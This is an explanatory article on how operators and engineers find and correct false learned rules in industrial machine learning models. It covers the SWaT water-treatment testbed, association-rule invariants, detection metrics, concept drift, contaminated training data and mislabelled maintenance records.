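# How operators correct false rules in industrial machine learning models

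## Industrial models, learned rules and the people who know the plant

Factories, refineries and waterworks record what their sensors measure and what their pumps and valves do, often once a second and for years. A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in these records and uses them to make predictions, such as the quality of a product, the failure of a pump or the next reading of a gauge. Each pattern is a *learned rule*, which is sometimes an if-then statement that anyone can read and sometimes implicit in the numerical weights of a neural network.

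Some learned rules are false, meaning that they do not hold in the plant as it now runs. A rule may have been right until a crew replaced a valve. Or it may never have been right in general, because the recording covers a week of unusual operation or because someone labelled the examples wrongly. A *spurious rule* is a false rule that reflects an accident of the training data (the records from which the model learned) rather than how the process works. The records may not show which rules are false, but the people who run and maintain the plant can often tell, so correcting a model means adding their knowledge to it.

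Four kinds of model are common in plants. A soft sensor estimates a quantity that instruments cannot measure directly or continuously, such as the purity of a product that a laboratory analyses only a few times a day. An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when new data departs from it. A failure predictor uses vibration and other signals to estimate when a machine will break down, so that maintenance staff can plan the repair. A visual inspection model classifies products as sound or defective from camera images. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), most of them researchers at the automation company ABB, observe in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* that such models mostly advise, by highlighting information or recommending an action, and a person decides. A false rule therefore tends to reach the plant through a person who can object to it.

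### From if-then statements to network weights

In a soft sensor, a learned rule might be "if the temperature at the top of the column rises, then the impurity content rises". In a failure predictor, it might be "if this bearing vibrates above a certain level for a day, then the pump will fail within a month". In an inspection model, it might be "if the image contains a thin dark line, then the part has a scratch".

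Anomaly detectors often use *invariants*, relations that held in every record of the training data. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of 609 papers on detecting intrusions in industrial systems, gives the example of a water tank whose level is below the maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. If the valve is open while the tank is full, this breaks the invariant and the detector raises an alarm.

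A neural network can do the same job without written rules. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, built one to compare with their own invariants. It takes 60 seconds of sensor readings and the states of actuators (devices that act on the process, such as pumps and valves) and predicts the sensor readings one second later. If the real readings differ from the prediction by more than a threshold, the network raises an alarm. Its weights presumably encode the pattern that the level rises when the inlet valve is open, but an engineer who knows that this pattern no longer holds has no written rule to delete.

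### The SWaT testbed

Much of the research on industrial anomaly detectors uses recordings from one plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT is a working, scaled-down water treatment plant that produces about five gallons (19 litres) a minute. Lamberts and colleagues found its data in 9% of the papers they reviewed, more than any other public dataset of process measurements.

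*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes a water treatment plant with six stages. The plant takes in raw water, doses it with chemicals, filters it through fine membranes, destroys the remaining chlorine with ultraviolet light, removes inorganic impurities by reverse osmosis, and stores the treated water. The letters in each instrument's tag give its type, and the first digit gives its stage. LIT-101 measures the level in the raw water tank, MV-101 is the motorised valve that fills the tank, and P-101 is the pump that sends the water on to stage two.

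The team ran the plant for eleven days without a break and logged 51 sensor and actuator channels every second, 946,722 records in all. Seven days of normal operation serve as training data, though these include the first five to six hours, when the empty tanks were filling. During the other four days, the team launched 36 attacks, mostly by sending false sensor readings to the controllers. In one, they held the level reported by LIT-101 at 700 mm for twelve minutes and shut off P-101 to make the tank overflow. These four days serve as *held-out data*, records kept for testing a model and not used to train or correct it.

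SWaT was made for security research, so its test days contain sabotage rather than worn bearings. The difference matters less for an anomaly detector, which only compares new records with old ones. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) found that some devices behave differently in the test days even when they are working normally. This makes the dataset useful for studying false rules, though its makers probably did not intend that.

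Published counts for SWaT differ slightly. The dataset's home page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives 41 attacks for the same four days. Feng and colleagues count 24 sensors and 27 actuators, while Abdelaty and colleagues count 25 and 26. The sensor and actuator counts probably differ because the channel table in the original paper lists the level transmitter LIT-401 as an actuator.

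### Support and confidence

Two counts describe how well an if-then rule fits a recording. *Support* is the number of records that meet the rule's condition. *Confidence* is the share of those records in which the conclusion also holds. Suppose a log has 1,000 records, pump P-101 is on in 400 of them, and in 396 of those 400 the flow meter after the pump shows water moving. The rule "if P-101 is on, then water flows" has a support of 400, or 40% of the log, and a confidence of 396/400, or 99%. An invariant is a rule with a confidence of 100%. (Some researchers count as support only the records in which condition and conclusion both hold. For an invariant the two counts are equal.)

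Association rule mining finds such rules automatically. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), a survey, traces the method to market basket analysis, the study of which goods shoppers buy together. To adapt it to plants, Feng and colleagues first turn each second of the log into a list of true statements, such as "this valve is open" or "this level is below the point at which the pump switches". SWaT has 195 possible statements in their scheme. They then search for combinations of statements that occur often enough, and split each one into a condition and a conclusion wherever the confidence is exactly 100%. In their more permissive setting, a combination had to occur in more than 8% of the records, and more than 90% as often as its rarest member. This setting gave 17,737 invariants and a stricter one gave 5,805, compared with 38 from the design of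 the plant.

Nobody reads 17,737 rules carefully. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generate Invariants for a Smart Grid* (2022) reports more than 100,000, mined at 100% confidence and 60% support, and suggests that domain experts could each validate a subset. At a minute per rule, checking them all would take one person most of a working year.

The minimum support removes coincidences among rare events, but it doesn't remove rules about conditions that never varied. The SWaT log has a channel for pump P-603, which nobody had yet installed, and one for P-102, a standby pump that stayed off throughout the training week. "P-603 is off" and "P-102 is off" therefore have identical support and confidence, yet the rule for P-102 fails the first time the main pump breaks down and P-102 has to start. Someone has to know what the two pumps are to tell these rules apart.

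### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Other measures describe the predictions of a whole model. For example, a test log might contain 10,000 records, 500 of them from a period of real trouble. A detector raises an alarm on 600 records, and 400 of these alarms are correct.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, here 400/600, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of troubled records on which the detector raises an alarm, here 400/500, or 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Here that is 800/(800 + 200 + 100), or 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide where trouble is rare. This detector's accuracy is 97%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

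These figures all depend on the alarm threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. To compute it, one plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of normal records that trigger an alarm, here 200/9,500) at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen troubled record gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

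Recall has another weakness on plant data. Lamberts and colleagues point out that counting it record by record gives long events more weight than short ones. The SWaT results of Feng and colleagues show how much this can matter.

| Detector | Recall over all attack records | Mean recall per attack | False positive rate | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 rules from the plant's design | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.51% | 18 of 36 |
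| 17,737 mined invariants | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.12% | 33 of 36 |
| Neural network | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.57% | 11 of 36 |

An attack counts as detected here if the detector flags a larger share of the attack's records than of normal records. The design rules and the mined invariants have nearly equal overall recall but differ widely in how many attacks they detect. At one record a second, even a false positive rate of 0.12% produces about 100 false alarm records in a normal day, and 0.51% produces about 440.

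### The domain experts

A *domain expert* is anyone with working knowledge of the process. *Operators* run it from the control room or the line. They know, for example, that the last shift opened a bypass, or switched a valve to manual because its automatic control loop kept oscillating. Maintenance technicians know that a flow meter has read high since its last cleaning, or that a pump was replaced with a new model but kept its old tag. Process engineers know which relations follow from physics and which hold only for the current recipe. Quality engineers know where the labels came from, for instance that one inspector rejects parts another would pass. Plants seldom log such facts alongside the sensor data.

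The first release of SWaT's "normal" data begins while staff were draining the raw water tank, a maintenance job that lasted 30 minutes. The log shows the tank level changing with no flow in or out. A model could learn from this the false rule that tank levels can change without any flow. iTrust knew the cause and later released a second version without those 30 minutes.

Experts also differ in how much time they have. According to Kotriwala and colleagues, operators must respond quickly to short-term problems, and their expertise depends heavily on their individual experience in the specific plant. Process engineers have more theoretical knowledge and longer deadlines. Maintenance engineers can best judge whether predictions of equipment failure are correct. These descriptions come from experience in industrial projects, not a survey, but they suggest that the person who sees an alarm first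 is often not the one with time to work out why it is wrong.

Experts also have a different kind of knowledge from what a learning program can find. Webb (1996), in *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts*, argues that a program can only build rules from the attributes it is given. If the factor that matters is not among them, no amount of data will produce an accurate model, but an expert can notice the gap and add the attribute. Webb also says that experts are poor at turning their expertise into statements that a computer can execute, and that training and habit lead them to overlook things.

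They can also be slightly wrong, and a small error can cause false alarms. On a second testbed, a water distribution system called WADI, Feng and colleagues tested a design rule that a certain valve is off whenever a tank level is below 60. The rule caused 55 false alarms, while the version mined from data, which put the limit at about 59.04, caused none.

### Labels, rules and comments on explanations

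*Operator feedback* is any judgement by a domain expert that is used to change a model. It comes in three forms. A label is a verdict on a single case, such as "this alarm was false" or "this weld is sound". A rule is an if-then statement that the expert writes or amends, such as "if the tank is being cleaned, then ignore the level alarm". A comment on an explanation is the expert's response to the inputs or conditions that led to a prediction. For example, the expert might reply that the outdoor temperature has no bearing on this fault.

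Labels require the least from the expert, but each one covers only one case. A rule covers every case that meets its condition, including cases the expert did not think of. A comment lets the expert reject a wrong reason without supplying the right one. Webb built a program, The Knowledge Factory, that accepted similar input to all three. Experts could work through example cases with it, edit its rules, and mark a rule as deficient without specifying a repair. In informal trials, doctors and financial analysts had no difficulty reading and writing simple if-then rules, but the trials did not include plant staff.

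### Early history

Experts were reviewing machine-learned rules in industry well before neural networks became common there. Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, recount how Leech, in work published in 1984, derived rules for the quality of nuclear fuel pellets at Westinghouse and had experienced process engineers review them before technicians used them. Around 1990, according to a summary by Jeng and colleagues, Buntine and Stirling had an expert work interactively with a set of induced rules so that the expert's knowledge and the rules could be checked against each other. Evans and Fisher (1994) used learned rules to reduce banding, grooves that form on the cylinders of printing presses. Each incident stopped a press for about an hour and a half on average, according to their account as quoted in *C5.0*, a software tutorial. Technicians at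 the printer R. R. Donnelley suggested which factors to record, and printing teams then worked from the learned rules. Incidents fell from 384 in 1990 to 135 in 1991 and 66 in 1992, though there was no comparison plant. A steel works at Jesenice in Slovenia used learned rules to judge the condition of a rolling emulsion, the mix of oil and water that cools and lubricates the mill. The rules stopped performing when the works changed the emulsion and its supplier, and editing them by hand did not help. Langley and Simon report that relearning from new examples succeeded only after the developers had worked out a new set of attributes with the plant's expert.

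## Rules that go out of date when equipment or the process changes

When the steel works at Jesenice changed its emulsion, its old records became *stale data*, records that were correct when made but describe equipment or a process that has since changed. A model trained on them keeps the old rules because the records don't show when those rules stopped applying.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

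A model predicts an outcome y, such as the purity of a product, from inputs x, such as temperatures and valve positions. P(x) is the probability of each combination of inputs, and P(y given x) is the probability of each outcome for a particular combination of inputs. A rule such as "if the temperature at the top of the column rises, then the impurity content rises" is a statement about P(y given x).

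Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University define *covariate shift* as a change in P(x) while P(y given x) stays the same. For example, a boiler might run at half load all summer and at full load in winter, but otherwise behave as before. In *concept drift*, P(y given x) changes, so the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. Some researchers, including Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, use the term more loosely for any change in the data over time. The narrower meaning is more useful in a plant because it identifies cases where a rule about the outcome has become false.

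A change in inputs alone can still make a model's predictions less accurate. Most models are approximations and fit best where they had many training records. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve will be wrong further along, even though the curve has not changed. Anomaly detectors are even more vulnerable because some of their rules describe the inputs. For example, the rule "This reading lies between 251 and 272" describes the input distribution, P(x), and becomes false as soon as normal readings leave that range.

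Engineers usually test a model on records picked at random from the same months as the training records. Both sets then contain the same mix of conditions, so the test can miss both kinds of change. *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality* (2025) shows this on a machine that presses molten plastic into moulds. The researchers trained a neural network on 100 parts to predict product weight. The errors centred on zero when they split the production run at random, but the errors on the later parts were biased to one side when they split it in order of time.

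### Sudden, gradual and recurring changes

Changes also differ in pace. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift, and notes that the pattern affects how to detect the drift and adapt to it.

Most deliberate changes are sudden. A new valve or sensor, a recalibration, a firmware update or a new setpoint (the value a controller tries to hold) takes effect within minutes. Abdelaty and colleagues give the example of a motorised valve replaced by one with different operating modes. A change can also look trivial. *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring* (Letzgus, 2020) shows a gearbox bearing that ran clearly hotter after a scheduled service in which the crew exchanged a cooling fluid. Any rule that used the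 old temperature as the limit for a healthy bearing became false that day.

Wear gradually changes how a machine processes material. In injection moulding, an eroded screw melts the plastic unevenly, and a worn check ring lets some of it flow backwards. *Concept Drift in Industrial Material Processing* (Marijan, Igel and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavy wear in large processing plants shifts the data, so that neural networks perform worse over time. Sensor readings also drift as the sensors age. *Multimodal AI for Real‐Time Food Safety and Quality*, a review, describes electronic noses (arrays of gas sensors) whose readings can rise by 5–10% in six months, after which a model may flag normal products as anomalous. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the sensors against a reference sample, but if a model has already learned from the drifted readings, recalibration suddenly changes its inputs.

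Feedstock usually changes suddenly, when a new delivery arrives. The injection-moulding researchers measured an average difference of 6.8% in viscosity between batches of nominally the same plastic. If a plant alternates between two suppliers, the change recurs. Seasonal changes recur too. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* lists seasonal feedwater, sensor replacement and new cleaning chemistry among the causes of shift in membrane plants. Unlike records of a scrapped valve, last winter's records are still useful in July, because the plant will need them again.

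One dataset can contain several of these patterns. *An online intelligent detection method for slurry density* found both sudden and gradual drift in just 800 samples from the grinding and classification stages of a mineral-processing plant, where the ore varied and the equipment aged.

### Measured cases

In the SWaT recordings, the readings from AIT201, a sensor that measures the conductivity of the water in stage two, changed between training and test. Abdelaty and colleagues report that they ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre during the training days and from 168 to 267 during the test days. A detector that had learned the training range as a rule would raise an alarm on every reading below 251. In the related WADI testbed, one flow meter ranged from 0 to 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training and from 0 to 3.3 in the test. The ranges do not show whether the water or the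 instruments changed, though someone at the testbed might know.

*AI based Safety System for Employees of Manufacturing Industries in Developing Countries* (Das, Panda and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that monitored computer-controlled metal-cutting machines in a factory. Its rules covered the order and duration of operations, and it warned the operator when a step looked wrong. Between March and May 2017, the product description changed, and so did the times for operations 6, 7 and 10, significantly. The researchers attribute the false alarms in operations 6 and 7 to the redefined work. Overall, 3.2% of alarms came from such changes and 1.19% were false for other reasons, so changes accounted for nearly three quarters of the unneeded alarms. Operators acted on the remaining 95.61%, but the paper gives the same figure for the system's overall accuracy, so the breakdown may be less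 exact than it looks. When operators repeatedly dismissed an alarm, the system built a new model, which took about three hours.

*Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) describes a clearer case of concept drift on a semiconductor plant's etching line, which removes material from silicon wafers to form a pattern. A soft sensor estimated the depth of the etch from the machine's readings. When the line introduced a new product with the same recipe, processing time went from being weakly associated with etch depth to being strongly associated with it, and the model's mean error rose from 10.03 to 44.34. The model could not have detected the new product from the recipe, but the people who scheduled the product knew the date it was introduced.

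The cause is harder to isolate at a 660-megawatt coal-fired power station in Pakistan. Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, trained a neural network on January data to predict the pressure drop of the flue gas across an air preheater. It explained 98% of the variance in test data from the same month. The model counted as failed once its daily error exceeded twice the test error three times in a row, which happened between 7 and 10 April. The inputs had certainly shifted. The population stability index, a common measure that compares the share of readings in each interval of values between two periods, ranged from 1.89 to 23.15, and a rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. However, the researchers had also deliberately changed the averaging interval of the data from ten minutes to eight, and they name this as one reason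 for the failure. A very accurate model can therefore fail within three months, but this case doesn't show how much of the failure came from changes at the plant.

Ashraf and colleagues also found that correlations between the variables had changed, and they take this as a sign of concept drift. The injection-moulding researchers argue similarly from the correlation between melt time and product weight, which fell from 0.65 to 0.32 over 15 consecutive parts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlation also depends on how widely the input varies. If weight depends linearly on melt time with constant noise, the same fall occurs when the spread of melt times shrinks to about 40% of what it was, with no change in P(y given x). The growth in the original model's error is stronger evidence. Its root mean square error rose from 0.0365 on parts 101 to 236 to 0.0771 on parts 365 to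 400.

### An example with a replaced valve

A rule's confidence can fall slowly after equipment changes, as an invented example shows. A model has learned that if the controller tells a valve to open, the flow rises above 2 cubic metres an hour within five seconds. The rule held in 980 of the 1,000 valve openings in the log, so its confidence is 98%. A technician then fits a new valve that opens more slowly, and from that day the rule holds in only 15% of cases.

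If the system pools all its data, the confidence after n new records is (980 + 0.15n)/(1,000 + n).

| New records since the replacement | Pooled confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 1,371 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 36% |

The rule appears more often right than wrong until about 1,370 new records have arrived. If the valve opens three times a day, that takes well over a year. The delay grows with the number of old records. With 10,000 of them at the same confidence, it would take about 13,700 new ones. So if plants pool all their old and new records, operators at a plant that has kept good records for a decade will notice the change later than those at a plant that began last month.

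Automatically discarding old data helps to some extent. If the system uses only the latest 1,000 records, an outdated rule's confidence drops below one half after about 580 new records. But this also discards data on rare events and seasonal conditions that still matter.

The technician who fitted the valve can do much better, because the replacement date is enough to separate the old records from the new. Suppose the rule fails in at least four of the first five openings after the replacement. If its true confidence were still 98% and the openings were independent, this would happen less than one time in a million. Five records are therefore enough to reject the old rule, though not to learn a good new one. Only the records that depend on the valve are out of date, so those about the reverse osmosis unit at the other end of the plant are as good as before.

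### What a drift detector computes

Where nobody supplies a date, a statistical drift detector can look for one. A standard method, which the injection-moulding researchers used, is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the readings of one sensor in an old period with those in a new period. For every value v, one calculates the share of old readings at or below v, written F_old(v), and the share of new readings at or below v, written F_new(v). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

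D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

D is 0 if the two shares agree at every value and 1 if the two sets of readings do not overlap. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. For large samples of n and m independent readings, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

AIT201 had no readings below 251 in training. If 60% of the test readings were below 251, D would be at least 0.60. The threshold is 0.19 with 100 readings from each period, so the test would detect a change. In the injection-moulding data, the p-value was 0.017 for melt time and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for the temperature of the returning cooling water.

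Large samples make the test oversensitive. With two full days of readings taken once a second, the threshold falls to about 0.0065, so a difference of less than one percentage point can count as a change. Consecutive readings are also far from independent, which raises the rate of false detections above the nominal 5%.

Inputs may also change significantly without reducing the model's performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports an example from fraud detection rather than a plant. In each of four later periods, between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted significantly, yet a classifier trained on the earlier period showed no significant loss of performance. Conversely, if the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(y given x), changes while the inputs keep their old distribution, a test on the inputs will not detect the change.

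Other detectors therefore monitor the prediction error, but they need the true outcome, which may come from a laboratory hours later. The digital-twin review notes that errors may rise only after the underlying distribution has changed, which delays detection, especially when the drift is gradual. At the power station, for example, the failure limit required three bad daily averages in a row.

### Why a detected change does not reveal its cause

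In the valve example, a detector would eventually report that the flow now rises more slowly. Maintenance may have fitted a slower valve, in which case the rule is out of date and the model should learn a new one. Or the old valve may be sticking, in which case the rule still describes a healthy valve and the alarms should continue until someone repairs it. Or the plant may have switched to a thicker product, in which case the old rule will be right again when the previous product returns. The flow readings could be the same in all three cases, and so would D and its p-value. No refinement of the test can then tell the cases apart, because the readings don't show why the flow rises more slowly.

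This makes automatic relearning risky. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that when a system detects a new regime, it should suspend its anomaly decisions and retrain on data from the new normal conditions. That works well for a new valve, but if a valve is sticking, it would switch off a correct alarm and teach the model that sticking is normal. Where the plant monitors changes to process parameters directly, the same paper suggests scheduling the retraining in advance, which avoids the guesswork for those changes.

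Letzgus's study of wind turbines suggests how common the problem is. It covered 600 signals, mostly temperatures, recorded from 33 turbines over more than two years. One third of the signals, and over half of the gearbox signals, contained at least one abrupt or gradual change in behaviour. The causes included failing sensors, failing components and maintenance work. For more than 90% of the signals, Letzgus's best algorithm correctly judged whether there was a change, but detecting a change does not identify its cause.

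The pattern of a change can suggest its cause. According to Letzgus, gradual changes almost always come from faults, while abrupt ones can come from faults or maintenance. A change that later reverses usually comes from a fault that someone fixed. A component failure rarely makes a temperature fall. Each of these patterns has exceptions, and a permanent change may come from a fault that nobody has found or thought worth fixing. Letzgus had log files and information about major maintenance, and compared each signal with those of at least five neighbouring turbines. Letzgus also notes that analysts seldom have complete information about causes.

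### Locating and explaining drift

Some recent methods try to show where a change began. One approach, which Komnick and colleagues build on, is to train a model to predict from a record's readings when the record was made. The model can do better than guessing only if the data have changed over time, and the inputs it relies on to do so are among those that changed.

One new valve in a plant alters many variables at once, such as the flow, the tank level and the running time of the pump, which makes the source of the change hard to find. Komnick and colleagues add time as a variable to a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They estimate the graph from the data by testing which variables are statistically independent of each other. If an arrow runs directly from time to a variable, that variable itself has changed, and the variables further along the arrows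 have changed as a result.

They tested this on census and school data in which they had planted known changes. The method identified the changed variable in nine of ten runs in one scenario and in all ten in another. In a scenario with three changed variables, it found all three in eight runs. These results are good given that the estimated graphs were otherwise poor. On the original school data, the algorithm recovered only 8 of 26 true arrows correctly. None of the tests used industrial data, where readings are continuous and feedback loops are common, and the method's graphs do not allow loops.

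If the method carried over to a plant, it could narrow the channels a technician checks first from about fifty to one or two. The result would still depend on what the plant records. If no sensor measures how fast the valve opens, the arrow from time would point to the flow instead, and the technician would have to identify the valve as the cause.

*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) uses counterfactuals to identify what kind of change has occurred. A counterfactual is an altered input that would have led to a different prediction. In an artificial test, two groups of records swapped labels while their inputs stayed the same. The averages for each class changed greatly, but they could have changed the same way if the groups themselves had moved. Disagreement between the old and new models showed only that the change was severe. Comparing counterfactuals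 from before and after the change revealed that the labels had switched. In a factory, this comparison might show a quality engineer that the verdicts on certain parts had reversed, but not whether the customer had changed the specification or an inspector had misread it.

Written records can sometimes supply the cause. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes ROAM, a system that uses a large language model to read shift logs and maintenance records together with a few process signals. It then applies a limited correction to the output of an existing soft sensor. If the records are unclear or the signals conflict, it reduces the correction or returns to the original model. A log entry with the time of the valve replacement would be enough to date the change. If the crew logged only the hours they worked, ROAM would have little evidence besides the signals,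 and someone would have to ask the crew.

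## False rules from abnormal operation and wrong labels

Some false rules were never true in general, so separating old records from new ones by the date of a change does not help. The records may cover only one way of running the plant or include an unnoticed fault. Someone may have labelled the examples wrongly or too late. Controllers and maintenance crews also respond to plant conditions, and their actions can hide or reverse the relation between a cause and its outcome.

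### Data from a single operating mode

The rule that SWaT's standby pump P-102 is always off comes from a recording of this kind. Abdelaty and colleagues found that the pump also runs during normal operation on the test days. If the main pump, P-101, stops unexpectedly, the controller starts P-102 at once, and a model trained on the first week treats this normal takeover as an anomaly. Operators then get a false alarm about the working pump just when the main pump has failed.

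Dropping channels that never change, a common precaution, doesn't solve the problem. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) dropped seven SWaT channels that stayed constant in all the recordings they used. They kept P-102 because it changes during the test days. An engineer who had only the training week would have dropped it too, leaving the model with no direct signal that the standby pump had started. The model would probably still have learned that no water reaches stage two when P-101 is off, a rule that fails when the standby pump starts.

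Continuous plants run at steady state by design, so years of records may cover few conditions. Data cleaning can narrow the range further. One common method discards every reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Data Quality Over Quantity* that this may not work if the process has several operating modes. If a process spends a share q of its time in a second mode, and its readings vary little within each mode, the second mode lies √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the overall mean, which is more than three whenever q is below 10%. For a furnace that runs at low load for 5% of the year, this method would discard all the low-load records, and a detector trained on the rest would raise an alarm every time the load dropped.

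### Abnormal periods recorded as normal

Keeping every record is also risky, because an anomaly detector learns to accept any bypass, period of manual control or hidden fault in its "normal" data. The half hour in which SWaT's staff drained a tank made up only 0.3% of the training week, so such periods may be too short to matter.

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues tested how much contamination eleven detectors can tolerate. They trained each detector on normal SWaT records contaminated in one of three ways. The first was to add randomly chosen attack records, as might happen if someone labeled a period of abnormal operation as normal. The second was to add the attack records closest to the average normal record, which resemble a mild fault. The third was to put small random errors into some of the normal records. They added or altered a number of records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the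 clean training data. At one record a second, 1% is about 46 minutes of operation.

They ran every combination three times, which gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. They set each alarm threshold on correctly labelled validation records and measured F1 on separate test records. The table shows each detector's largest loss of F1 across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | How it judges a record | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
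| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM autoencoder | How well a neural network reconstructs 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of the 20 nearest training records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to the 10 nearest training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | How well a neural network reconstructs the record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
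| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the training records | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from a linear summary of the training records | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based detector | How rare each channel's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to clusters of training records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the record | 0.733 | 0.000 |
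| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Randomly chosen attack records did the most damage. At a level of only 1%, they lowered the F1 of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to 0.335 and that of the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to 0.440. Attack records close to the normal average harmed the neighbour-based detectors mainly at higher levels. Small random errors had little effect, though the researchers tested only one size of error.

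The nearest-neighbour detector's performance probably collapsed because records from the same attack are so similar. An attack that lasts ten minutes can produce hundreds of nearly identical records. Once a handful of them are in the training data, any other record from that attack has five close neighbours there and looks normal. By contrast, a histogram of all the records hardly changes when 1% of them are wrong. However, the most stable detectors were not the best ones. The isolation forest's performance did not drop, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data.

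For most of the detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so attack records in the training and test data often came from the same attacks, sometimes only seconds apart. The results therefore apply best to a hidden fault that continues or returns in the same form. If the later fault is only similar to the hidden one, the harm might be smaller. But a plant that overlooked a fault in its training data would probably also overlook it in its validation data, which would make the alarm threshold wrong too.

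A simple filter for abnormal periods can remove too much data. Siang and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tries to exclude shutdowns by deleting every record with a low feed rate. This also deletes records of process upsets and instrument faults from other periods, which may be useful. They recommend consulting shift logs and alarm records to identify abnormal conditions.

### Wrong and late labels

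A label can record the wrong verdict, machine or time. *Label noise* is the general term for such errors, whether they are random or follow a pattern.

Failure predictors often take their labels from maintenance records. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, used a large language model to relabel 16,316 such records from 31 wind farms. One record described the replacement of worn brake pads in the drive train, but its system field read "Hydraulic Systems" and its action field was empty. The language model changed the maintenance type of 24.5% of the records. Most of these changes were from "corrective" to categories such as preventive maintenance, inspection or reset. A failure predictor trained to treat every "corrective" job as a failure would have learned from many events in which nothing had broken.

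Carelessness explains only part of that figure, because the researchers had selected records of just two types, corrective and predictive, and sorted them into six using their own definitions. The new labels also contain errors. The first author checked a sample of 800 records against the technicians' notes and judged 87.3% of the maintenance types correct.

Some records also refer to the wrong machine. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) lists the errors in the vehicle logs of a Colombian industrial group. Some entries had a device number or name where the licence plate should have been, which broke the link to the vehicle's history. Others described vehicles outside the monitored fleet. If a repair is missing from a vehicle's history, the model's data shows readings changing suddenly from worn to healthy with no recorded cause.

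According to *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders*, categorization errors are especially common when the available categories do not match what the technician needs to describe. People may also have reasons to avoid a category. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) describes a screen at each workstation that asked operators why production had stopped, with choices including operator error, unavailable tools, machine breakdown and random stoppage. Operators almost never chose operator error. They found the task time-consuming and said they would often default to random stoppage. A model trained on these answers would learn that operators hardly ever cause stoppages, and more answers of the same kind would strengthen that rule.

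The laboratory results that soft sensors use as labels can also be wrong or mistimed. Siang and colleagues explain that each result must be matched to the plant's readings from when the sample was taken, which may be hours or days before the result arrives. Operators often mark that moment with a switch. If they press it too early or too late while conditions are changing, the model learns to associate the product's quality with the wrong conditions. In one case, two bad samples were enough to produce false rules about a wastewater plant.

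Fault labels tend to be late. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (Alamir and Dion, 2024) notes that operators may mark a machine as faulty only when they notice the effects, or at the next inspection round. A detector that flags the fault earlier then appears to raise false alarms.

Suppose a fault begins at 8:00, an operator marks it at 14:00, and the crew repairs it at 20:00. A detector raises an alarm every minute from 8:20 until the repair. According to the records, 340 of these alarms are false and 360 are correct, so the detector's precision is 51%, even though every alarm was right. A detector that raised no alarms until 14:00 would score 100%. A model trained on these labels would also learn that the readings between 8:00 and 14:00 are normal, so it would tend to detect the next fault no earlier than the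 operator did.

The opposite error occurs when operators mark a machine as faulty until it is repaired, even though the fault shows only some of the time. Alamir and Dion's example is a defective brake, which affects the readings only during braking. All the other records from that period look normal but have a fault label.

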